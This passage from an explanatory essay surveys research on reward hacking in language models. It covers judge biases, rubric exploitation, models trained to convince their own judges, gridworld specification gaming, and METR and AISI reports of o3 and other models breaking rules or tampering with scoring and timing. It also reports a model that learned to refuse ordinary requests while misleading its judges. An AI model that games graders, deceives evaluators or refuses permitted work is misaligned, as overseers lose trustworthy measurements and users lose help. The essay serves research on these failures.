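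They may not help if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. Among 10,000 drafts, the largest error would typically be around 100, while the highest true quality would be only about 3.9. The judge would almost always choose the draft with the largest error, which would be about average in true quality, so the company would gain almost nothing from writing 10,000 drafts instead of one.

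In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, harder optimisation keeps raising true quality. If errors are heavy-tailed enough, true quality falls back to where it started. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't rule this out, because a policy can get a very high average score by producing an extreme output very rarely, which barely changes its probabilities. The scores of the two reward models they tested looked light-tailed. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 also avoids this particular failure, because its errors are bounded.

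But Kwa and colleagues also say that the independence of a judge's errors from true quality seems to fail in practice. A judge that overrates jokes makes its largest errors on lessons where jokes have replaced the exercises, which are worse lessons. Harder optimisation can then lower true quality even if every score stays between 0 and 10.

Real judges do worse than the one in the example, which captured 71 percent of the gain available from perfect selection (1.25 out of 1.77). Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply captured 21 percent of the possible gain. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, largely because both tended to be lower for the same prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and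 GPT-5 gave both replies the same score in two thirds of pairs. In a separate test with pairs, some of them easy, asking GPT-5 to compare the two replies directly raised the share of the gain captured from 21 to 61 percent.

A weak judge wastes effort and can give a false impression of success. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. For a single solution, its approval rate was about 47 percent, and 27 percent passed the hidden tests. Choosing the solution it rated highest out of 16 raised the approval rate by about 41 points, to 88 percent, but raised the pass rate by only 2 points, to 29 percent.

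### Revising the same essay

An early study of repeated revision used models that are now obsolete, but its design is still useful. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays written for college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. A second copy, the author, rewrote it, and the pair repeated this five times. Other runs used GPT-4 in both roles. The judge and author both used a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. People with a background in the humanities rated the essays on the same rubric, with three raters per essay, and did not see the other versions.

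The scores GPT-3.5 gave its essays rose well above the human ratings and stayed there, while the human ratings fell at the last revision. Revising the essays to raise a judge's score was enough to produce this gap, without further training. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of scores rose throughout. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the human ratings of its later revisions rose.

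The gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ratings depended on how many earlier rounds of the exchange the author and judge had each seen, which was either one or three. The gap was clear only when both saw the same number, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, shown only one finished essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ratings. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge had come to misread the rubric in the same ways. A teacher who asks for repeated revisions of a lesson in one conversation can therefore get a more accurate assessment by pasting the latest version into a new conversation.

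### Training a model on its own verdicts

A fresh conversation protects much less once training changes the model that writes the answers. In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered each of a set of school mathematics problems four times, then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou used direct preference optimisation to make the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones, repeated this once, and compared the final answers with the correct ones. The model had to answer without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of mistakes for training to work on.

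The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. The model had learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. This inflation disappeared when Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge's verdicts had caused it.

The model had learned more than the quirks of one judge. The table shows the percentage of its wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after training. The panel accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all did.

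| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Panel of three | 44 | 55 |

Training the model with the panel's verdicts as the reward made the problem worse. After training, 73 percent of the model's wrong answers passed all three judges.

How far a judge can overstate accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If 84 percent of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer overstates accuracy by 16 points, which is the maximum. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 84 percent and the overstatement after training was 9 points. With Gemma as both writer and judge, the overstatement appeared in only three of five training runs.

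Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing nearly eliminated the problem. Qwen3-4B accepted 72 percent of wrong answers in a sample when told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, but 1.2 percent when it had to write its own answer first, even though it could still see the other answer. Seeing a plausible solution had apparently stopped the judge from working out its own. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the task. In the programming test, it slightly increased Qwen3-1.7B's overstatement because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

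It also requires answers that either match or don't, whereas two excellent lessons on fractions may have nothing in common. Before reading any drafts, the judge could instead write down what a good lesson for this class needs. Zhou mentions committing to a rubric this way as future work.

### Meeting the criteria and missing the point

Training against a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, using either GPT-4o-mini or the much more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

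To measure misapplied criteria, the researchers took each criterion that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and counted how often all three panel members disagreed with the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit when a reply met only part of a criterion (36 percent of cases), merely implied what the criterion required (35 percent), or was on the right topic without making the right point (29 percent). For example, a lesson that only asks a question might get credit for "asks a question and gives pupils time to answer".

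Even after training with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel models preferred the trained model's reply only when they used the medical rubrics. They chose it on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's reply on 78.4 percent without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

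Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics' criteria. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could be bloated, misleading or beside the point. The trained model wrote longer replies with more factual claims, and more of those claims were false, much as happened when the persuasive chatbots packed in facts.

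The preference for the original model is also only a judgement by language models, because no people compared the final replies. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics. One could argue that the longer answers contained useful advice that a general reader undervalues, but the increase in false claims is harder to defend.

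A badly worded criterion can cause problems even when it is applied correctly. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks to "improve my Spanish". Criteria based only on that phrase reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, whatever the rest of the prompt reveals about the user, and training on them teaches the model to focus on the phrase and ignore the context. The rubric writers therefore first read several replies and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. For "more engaging", they might write that this class stops listening when the teacher explains for more than five minutes, and then base the criteria on that.

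The instructions given to a language model judge can have a similar flaw. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that raised its score by making a meaningless change that suited the wording of the judge's prompt. The developers had tuned that prompt until the judge's verdicts matched people's labels 80 percent of the time on 15 directories of code. With the same prompt, the verdicts matched 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

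Shan and Shao compare exploiting a rubric to overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of one estimate of quality instead of quality itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy suited to overfitting, which is to hide a random selection of the criteria at every training step so that the model can't rely on a template that meets the same criteria every time. This should make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't restore a requirement that is missing from the rubric.

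### How training finds a judge's tastes

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited or when it began to do so. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added biases to the reward. One judge scored each reply against a rubric. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed layout, a blessing or praise for the reply itself. If it found the feature, the program added a bonus of 0.5. The researchers could track the rubric score and the bonus separately while Qwen3-4B trained on their sum.

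In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. The model generally took longer to find a bias if the rewarded feature was less common in good replies than in bad ones early in training, because a feature that often accompanies good replies gets reinforced along with them. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced the rewarded feature in the two settings without hacking. If this holds for lessons, a judge's bias toward exclamation marks is more dangerous than a bias toward Latin, because lively lessons already contain exclamation marks.

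The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training on medical questions. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

A similar but much less serious problem arose in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. ChatGPT had offered a "Nerdy" personality whose prompt asked for playful language, a goal similar to "more engaging". In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage that personality tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other replies to the same problem. The personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.

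The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, where nobody had applied the reward. OpenAI suggests that later training on the model's own text contributed to this. A goblin in every one of ten thousand fractions lessons would be a problem, but a single goblin is harmless and may even be charming, which helps to explain why it earned a high reward and why the company took months to find the cause.

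Judges that reason before giving a score resist some of these tricks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every model ended up with high scores from its own judge and poor ones from GPT-OSS-120B. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither detailed rubrics nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it.

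Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, did this by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled judges into treating the refusal as correct. All of the roughly 100 replies the researchers inspected used this strategy. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, compared with 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5. The strategy still worked after the researchers rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to warn against it.

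A judge that reads language can be persuaded by the text it is judging. The game score in CoastRunners had loopholes, but it was computed by code, so it could not be exploited through persuasion. Stating the goal in words therefore removes exploits that depend on loopholes in code, but makes ones that depend on persuasion possible.

### Gaming a visible score without training

A model can also game a reward that someone else has written, and a goal in words might help correct this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested this with a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017. Several of the games keep two scores. The agent receives the *observed reward*, while a *hidden reward* measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, a small game similar to CoastRunners, the agent earns points by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction,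 but the designer wants it to complete laps.

The researchers gave the models the grid and the available actions, but no goal and no training on the games. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile and earned a hidden reward of 12.7 out of a possible 45 or so. In a game about watering tomatoes, where the agent can make dry plants look watered, it earned an observed reward of 13.3 but a hidden reward of only 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps in Boat Race without being asked and scored close to the maximum.

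I would not call all of this reward hacking, because nobody had told the models to race or to water anything. If points are the only clue to what the designer wants, collecting them is a reasonable guess. To check this, the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, and its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Stating the goal helped a lot, but the score was still less than half of what the Thinking version achieved without being told the goal.

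Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two rewards. Smaller Qwen models started near the bottom on both. After training on the observed reward in Boat Race, the 7B and 14B versions earned about 22 points of it by moving back and forth, but their hidden reward ended near 0. They found this trick so quickly that they never tried a full lap, which left training with no laps to reinforce. In another game, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

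The study didn't combine a stated goal with training, so it leaves open whether training would have overridden the instruction to complete laps. The mathematics tutor suggests it might have, since the version trained without a penalty gave away solutions even though its prompt told it not to. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models more prone to this kind of gaming.

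### Can a judge recognise an exploit?

Stating a goal in words still has an advantage: the instruction can cover cases its author never imagined, provided that the judge interprets it correctly. The program that kept score in CoastRunners could not detect that the boat was on fire and going in circles. A judge model that watched the race with the instruction "reward good racing" would probably detect this at once, even if the instruction's author had not anticipated it.

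Coding agents sometimes pass a set of tests without solving the problem. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of such cheating, judge models and hidden tests both helped detect it. The hidden tests weren't fully reliable, partly because they didn't always cover everything a program was supposed to do. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) measured how well judge models detect cheating on coding tasks. The best, Kimi K2.5, caught 87 percent of the cheats and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of the honest attempts.

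That detection rate is impressive, but it is less reassuring when the judge's score is used as a reward. If 100 out of 1,000 attempts were cheats, such a judge would miss 13 of them. If those 13 earn full marks, training makes attempts like them more common, so the judge misses a larger share of cheats. A detection rate measured on a fixed collection of attempts is therefore a best case. A fixed test can also mislead when comparing judges. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 14B judge that scored immediately agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than a 4B judge that reasoned first did, yet the models trained with the 14B judge did far worse by GPT-OSS-120B's scores.

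Adding a second judge provides little extra protection, as Zhou's panel showed. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed in 93.6 percent of runs on whether an agent had cheated. In a sample of 25 cases that people also judged, each model matched the human verdict in only 19. The researchers chose the sample to focus on disagreements, so it understates the judges' general accuracy, but people still rejected the shared verdict in 5 of the 23 cases where the two models agreed.

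The evidence on strong judges is mixed, even for a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. As a training judge for Mahmoud and colleagues, it showed no growing tendency to give undeserved credit. In the experiments with reasoning judges, an 8B model fooled it completely. Checking specific criteria may be harder to subvert than giving one overall score. The rubric training may also have stopped too soon to show the deceptive strategy, which took 700 to 1,000 steps to appear.

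A model's own interpretation of the words can also help show when the reward has stopped tracking quality. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same replies were without it. This is the log-ratio behind the as-if reward, with the rubric in place of "more engaging". The log-ratio shrinks as the model learns to write that way without the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end.

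Combining written criteria with code can also offset the weaknesses of each. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed code for every criterion that code can check and shows the judge only the material it needs for the rest, which gives the model less opportunity to persuade the judge. For the fractions lessons, a program could verify every sum, and a judge could look at the exercises without seeing the introduction that calls them thrilling. The company would still need a few teachers to read a random sample of lessons at intervals during training. If the judge's scores keep rising after the teachers' ratings have stopped, the company should go back to the version of the model from before that point.

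## Which goal the model inferred, and whether it acts on it

The judge model and the model that writes the lessons are both given the word "engaging". A judge that overrates jokes applies the word differently from the teacher, and the writing model can make the same mistake even when nobody scores its work. It could infer at least four goals from the word: to match its literal meaning, to do what the teacher wants, to win an evaluator's approval, or to produce the kind of text that usually has that label. Knowing which goal it inferred wouldn't tell us whether the model would act on it, because something else might compete with that goal.

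### Four goals in one phrase

Taken literally, an engaging lesson is one that holds pupils' attention. A small shark hidden on every page would hold their attention, but they might look for the sharks and skip the fractions. The teacher wants them to take an interest in the fractions. An evaluator, such as a head teacher who skims lesson plans, might approve a lesson because it lists its "interactive elements" at the top. Text that people label engaging, such as worksheets for sale, often has a cartoon mascot and many exclamation marks.

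*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how the literal content of a request can differ from what the speaker wants. Someone asks a wish-granting machine to move their mother away from the centre of a burning building. Throwing her out of the building would satisfy the wish as stated, but the person also cared about her health and many other things the wish left out. Current chat models rarely make such crude mistakes. For the fractions lesson, the label and the evaluator are more likely to mislead the model, because it has read a lot of text that people call engaging and its training rewarded approval.

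The pizza lesson could satisfy all four goals, so seeing a model write it is little evidence of which goal the model inferred. To distinguish the goals, a researcher needs requests for which they favour different lessons.

| Change to the request | Result if the model follows the teacher's wishes | Result that suggests another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Add that the pupils are 15 and find mascots babyish | The mascot disappears | The mascot stays (label) |
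| Replace "more engaging" with "better at holding pupils' attention" | The style hardly changes | The mascot and exclamation marks disappear (label) |
| Add that an inspector will count the questions, and that the teacher doesn't care about the count | The number of questions stays the same | The number of questions rises (evaluator) |
| Ask whether hidden sharks or folding paper strips would be better | The model picks the paper strips | The model picks the sharks (literal content) |

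The researcher would compare many drafts for each version of the request, because drafts vary by chance. Some results would still be ambiguous, since a model that adds questions for the inspector may be trying to spare the teacher trouble, despite what the teacher said. The researcher can't identify a unique reward function from behaviour, but can rule out a goal that favours a different lesson from the one the model writes.

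### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A system that doubts whether it has the right goal can treat the stated goal as evidence about the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this for numerical rewards in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assume that a designer picks a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta V(\tilde w,\, w^*)}$$

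Here $w^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde w$ is the one the designer wrote. $V$ measures how well the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in those situations scores under the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a good $\tilde w$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking about lava, which the robot later encounters. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the reward is no evidence that lava is safe. The robot therefore goes around the lava, whereas one that took the reward literally might drive straight across.

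Suppose the company from earlier considered two rewards for its printed lessons, minutes spent and brevity, and chose minutes. The printed lesson that takes the most minutes has 12 good exercises, and the shortest is a half-page summary. Three possible true goals seem equally likely at first, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Possible true goal | Value of the exercises | Value of the summary | Chance of choosing minutes | Probability afterwards |
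|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in fractions | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Time spent on the lesson | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Short lessons | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The choice of minutes nearly rules out short lessons as the goal, but it doesn't show whether the goal is interest or time, because the same printed lesson was best for both. The company then moves to tablets, where a lesson could include a fishing game that has nothing to do with fractions. Suppose the game is worth 12 if the goal is time, −5 if it is interest and 1 if it is short lessons. Its average value is 3.3, compared with 2.9 for the exercises, so a system that maximised the average would still choose the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot judge each plan by its worst result among the plausible true rewards. The worst result is −5 for the game and 1 for the exercises, so a system using this rule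 would choose the exercises.

This caution also blocks good new ideas. A trip to the playground with a tape measure could be a wonderful lesson, but under some plausible goal it would waste an afternoon.

The same reasoning applies to goals stated in words. A teacher who asks for a "more engaging" worksheet is probably picturing other worksheets, so the request is weak evidence about fishing games. Under inverse reward design, the listener considers which situations the speaker had in mind, whereas the pragmatic listener described earlier considers which other phrases the speaker could have used.

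### Keeping several goals and asking questions

A model that can talk to the teacher doesn't have to infer the goal from one phrase alone. It can keep a list of possible goals with probabilities and ask questions. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains how an assistant can calculate those probabilities and what it can do when the right goal is missing from the list.

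To update the list, the assistant estimates how likely a person with each goal would be to say what the user just said. It prompts a language model to play a person with that goal, then reads off the probability the model assigns to the user's words. Suppose the teacher says, "They've been sitting all morning." If that remark has a probability of 0.006 for someone who wants activities and 0.001 for someone who wants jokes, it favors activities over jokes by a factor of six.

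The true goal may not be on the list, so the assistant also calculates the probability of the remark for a person with no stated goal, which Ma and colleagues call "Unspecified". If the remark has a probability of 0.003 under "Unspecified", and all three goals start out equally likely, activities are now 60 percent likely, "Unspecified" 30 percent and jokes 10 percent. If the teacher then says, "They still talk about the volcano we built", jokes and ordinary activities may both explain the remark poorly. When "Unspecified" is the most likely goal, the assistant asks a language model for new candidates, such as "wants something dramatic to look at", and calculates the probabilities again. It also drops goals that have been the least likely for several rounds.

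Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping and on a simulated household robot, with language models playing the users. This test is easier than real use, because the same kind of system both makes the remarks and estimates how likely they are. Real users may say things that a language model playing a user wouldn't.

The method also assumes that the assistant is trying to do what the user wants and is only unsure what that is. If post-training has instead taught a model to seek approval, the model could ask thoughtful questions as another way to gain approval.

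### Recovering objectives from a trained model

All of these tests start from goals that somebody has thought of. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method for finding objectives nobody has listed. It tries to rewrite a reward used in training as a weighted sum of a few objectives in plain language.

The method needs copies of the model saved at several points during training. It begins with an empty list and repeats the following steps:

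1. Find prompts for which the current list does worst at explaining the reward.
2. Show a language model how the replies to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Have a judge model score replies on each proposed description, and pick the one that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward.
4. Keep it only if other judge models score replies similarly from the description alone, and if the average score follows a smooth trend through training.

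To check the results, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the recovered objectives and scored them with the original reward. These models consistently reached over 90 percent of the score of models trained on the original reward. That percentage is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For example, a score of 1 is 50 percent of 2, but adding 10 to both scores gives 11 and 12, and 11 is 92 percent of 12. Comparing methods on the same scale is more informative, and Obj-Disco often scored higher than simpler methods.

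In one run on a small open-source reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice and 0.27 to longer replies. It also found a misaligned objective, with a weight of 0.08, to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Across 34 runs, Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective 58.8 percent of the time, compared with 44.1 percent for checking against a fixed list of 15 objectives. Asking a language model to describe a random sample of replies never found one.

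Tests with human judges gave less clear results. When people saw example replies, they picked the right objective out of four 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In another test, people picked which of four models gave replies most like the original trained model's. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 percent of the time and the base model 20.6 percent of the time.

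Obj-Disco could show the lesson company that its reward for engagement actually rewarded length and jokes. But it explains the reward used in training, which may not be what the trained model pursues in new situations. It also can't be applied to a phrase in a prompt, because a prompt has no numerical reward or saved copies of the model from training.

### What the model weighs when it chooses words

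Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did study goals given in a prompt. They used a mathematical account of politeness that psychologists had developed for people. Someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give, say, one star out of five, and the speaker must choose among eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The account assumes that people favour replies with a high total utility:

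$$U = \omega_{\mathrm{inf}}U_{\mathrm{inf}} + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}}U_{\mathrm{soc}} + \omega_{\mathrm{pre}}U_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The informational part $U_{\mathrm{inf}}$ is high if the baker can work out the true rating. The social part $U_{\mathrm{soc}}$ is high if the reply leads the baker to believe the rating is good. The presentational part $U_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is high if the speaker makes the intended impression. The number $\phi$ describes that impression, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The weights $\omega$ set how much each part counts. The researchers estimated all these numbers from each model's choices, so this is a kind of as-if reward, restricted enough that data could count against it.

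Researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with instructions to be informative, to make the person feel good, or to do both. The estimates moved in sensible directions, but much further than people's do. For people, $\phi$ was 0.49 when they tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind. Models may also overreact to "more engaging", giving a teacher who wanted a slightly livelier lesson one that is far too lively.

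When the prompt asked models to make the person feel good, $\phi$ fell sharply and the presentational weight rose. The models gave relatively little weight to the truth and to the social part itself, a pattern Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy. On this account, the models favored replies that made them seem kind over replies that would make the baker feel good. Similarly, a lesson could look engaging to whoever reads the plan but not engage pupils.

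The researchers also followed small open-weight models through preference training. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. This fits the argument that much of how a model interprets a goal comes from pretraining, although the starting models had already received some instruction training.

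These estimates depend on the account being roughly right for language models. On choices not used in the fitting, its average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, so the fitted parameters do help predict new choices. Murthy and colleagues say that the three kinds of utility may not be the best for describing language models, and that the method doesn't easily extend to open-ended writing.

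### The genie that knows but doesn't care

People have argued for years about how reassured we should be if tests show that a model understands exactly what its teacher wants. In 2013 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, that responded to a common reassurance. According to that reassurance, an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and if an AI does understand, we can just tell it to be friendly.

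Bensinger replied that understanding a goal is different from having it. A very intelligent system would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps better than they did, but it would act on the goals they had built into it. They would have to build those goals in before the system was clever enough to tell them what the goals should be. If they got the goals wrong, the system could later recognise the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

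A decade later, Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett distinguishes three achievements:

- *Understanding* human values means having accurate knowledge of them somewhere in the system.
- *Specifying* them means having a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is.
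- *Caring* about them means acting to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett argues that specifying human values has turned out easier than MIRI expected, even if making a system care about them is as hard as ever. MIRI's researchers had often described specification as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron, after which the broom floods the room. GPT-4 can say which outcomes are good about as reliably as an ordinary person, and people can read its answers. Barnett agrees that MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

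Yudkowsky objected, in a comment on the essay, that predicting what people approve of had always been the easy part. He argued that the complexity of human wishes was a reason to think it would be hard to get them into an AI's *preferences*, since there is so much to get in and so much that could go wrong, and never a reason to think an AI couldn't predict them. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be part of such a machine if anyone could build one, but they don't solve the main problem. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was answering a claim the essay hadn't made.

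Another commenter tried to reconcile the opposing views by suggesting that a designer may no longer have to describe human values and can instead write code that asks GPT what is good. One critic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short an instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to the same information. A more technical objection was that better knowledge of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right goal more easily than the others.

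Barnett seems right about specification, at least in ordinary cases. Judge models now do the job Barnett described, and companies use their scores as rewards. But a function given to a powerful optimiser has to stay accurate while the optimiser searches for its mistakes, and models trained against rubrics have already found many. So a judge that is "about as good as an ordinary person" may be good enough to review lessons but not to train a model on millions of them.

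The participants also disagreed about whether the distinction between predicting and preferring makes sense for a language model, which acts by producing text. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, replied that current models do care about people's preferences. Kovarik said the problem is making powerful systems care *robustly*, so that they have no competing aims, apply the preferences correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. Kovarik's version of the problem is easier to test, because a researcher can look for cases where a model recognises what people want and does something else.

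### Models that recognise cheating and still cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many possible cases of this kind. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled part of the timing so that its program appeared to take almost no time.

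METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding explains part of the cheating.

Changing the instructions made almost no difference to o3's cheating on one task METR tested, which suggests that misunderstanding doesn't explain all of it. METR's prompts included requests not to cheat and to solve the task in the intended way, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller comparison of five models, also found that o3 cheated most, often after being told not to.

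The "no" answers are weaker evidence than they appear. Earlier results showed that a model can judge an answer correctly without using that judgement when it writes. Perhaps o3 could recognise cheating when asked, but nothing prompted it to check its plan beforehand. METR also suggests that a model might treat such tasks as games where finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge.

In 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran security tests on five leading models and counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. No prompt encouraged cheating, and the institute treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models said their actions were wrong less than half the time. In the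 other cases, they may have failed to see the problem or been unwilling to admit it. METR's ten out of ten therefore isn't typical of newer models.

Other runs are harder to explain as a failure to check. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, during the task, GPT-5.6 Sol expressed concern about prohibited actions and then took them, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

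Capable models don't inevitably cheat, though. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Cheating rates also vary widely for a single model. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another, where it eventually cheated in every run of one task. In the second collection, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider cheating. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the situation as well as on the model's understanding or goals.

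A low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only to the extent that the tests would have caught subtle cheating. METR warns that penalising the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Cheating on the fractions lesson would be less dramatic. A model might correctly answer, if asked, that a list of "interactive elements" doesn't help pupils, but still include one because evaluators have liked such lists.

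### A correct reward can still teach the wrong goal

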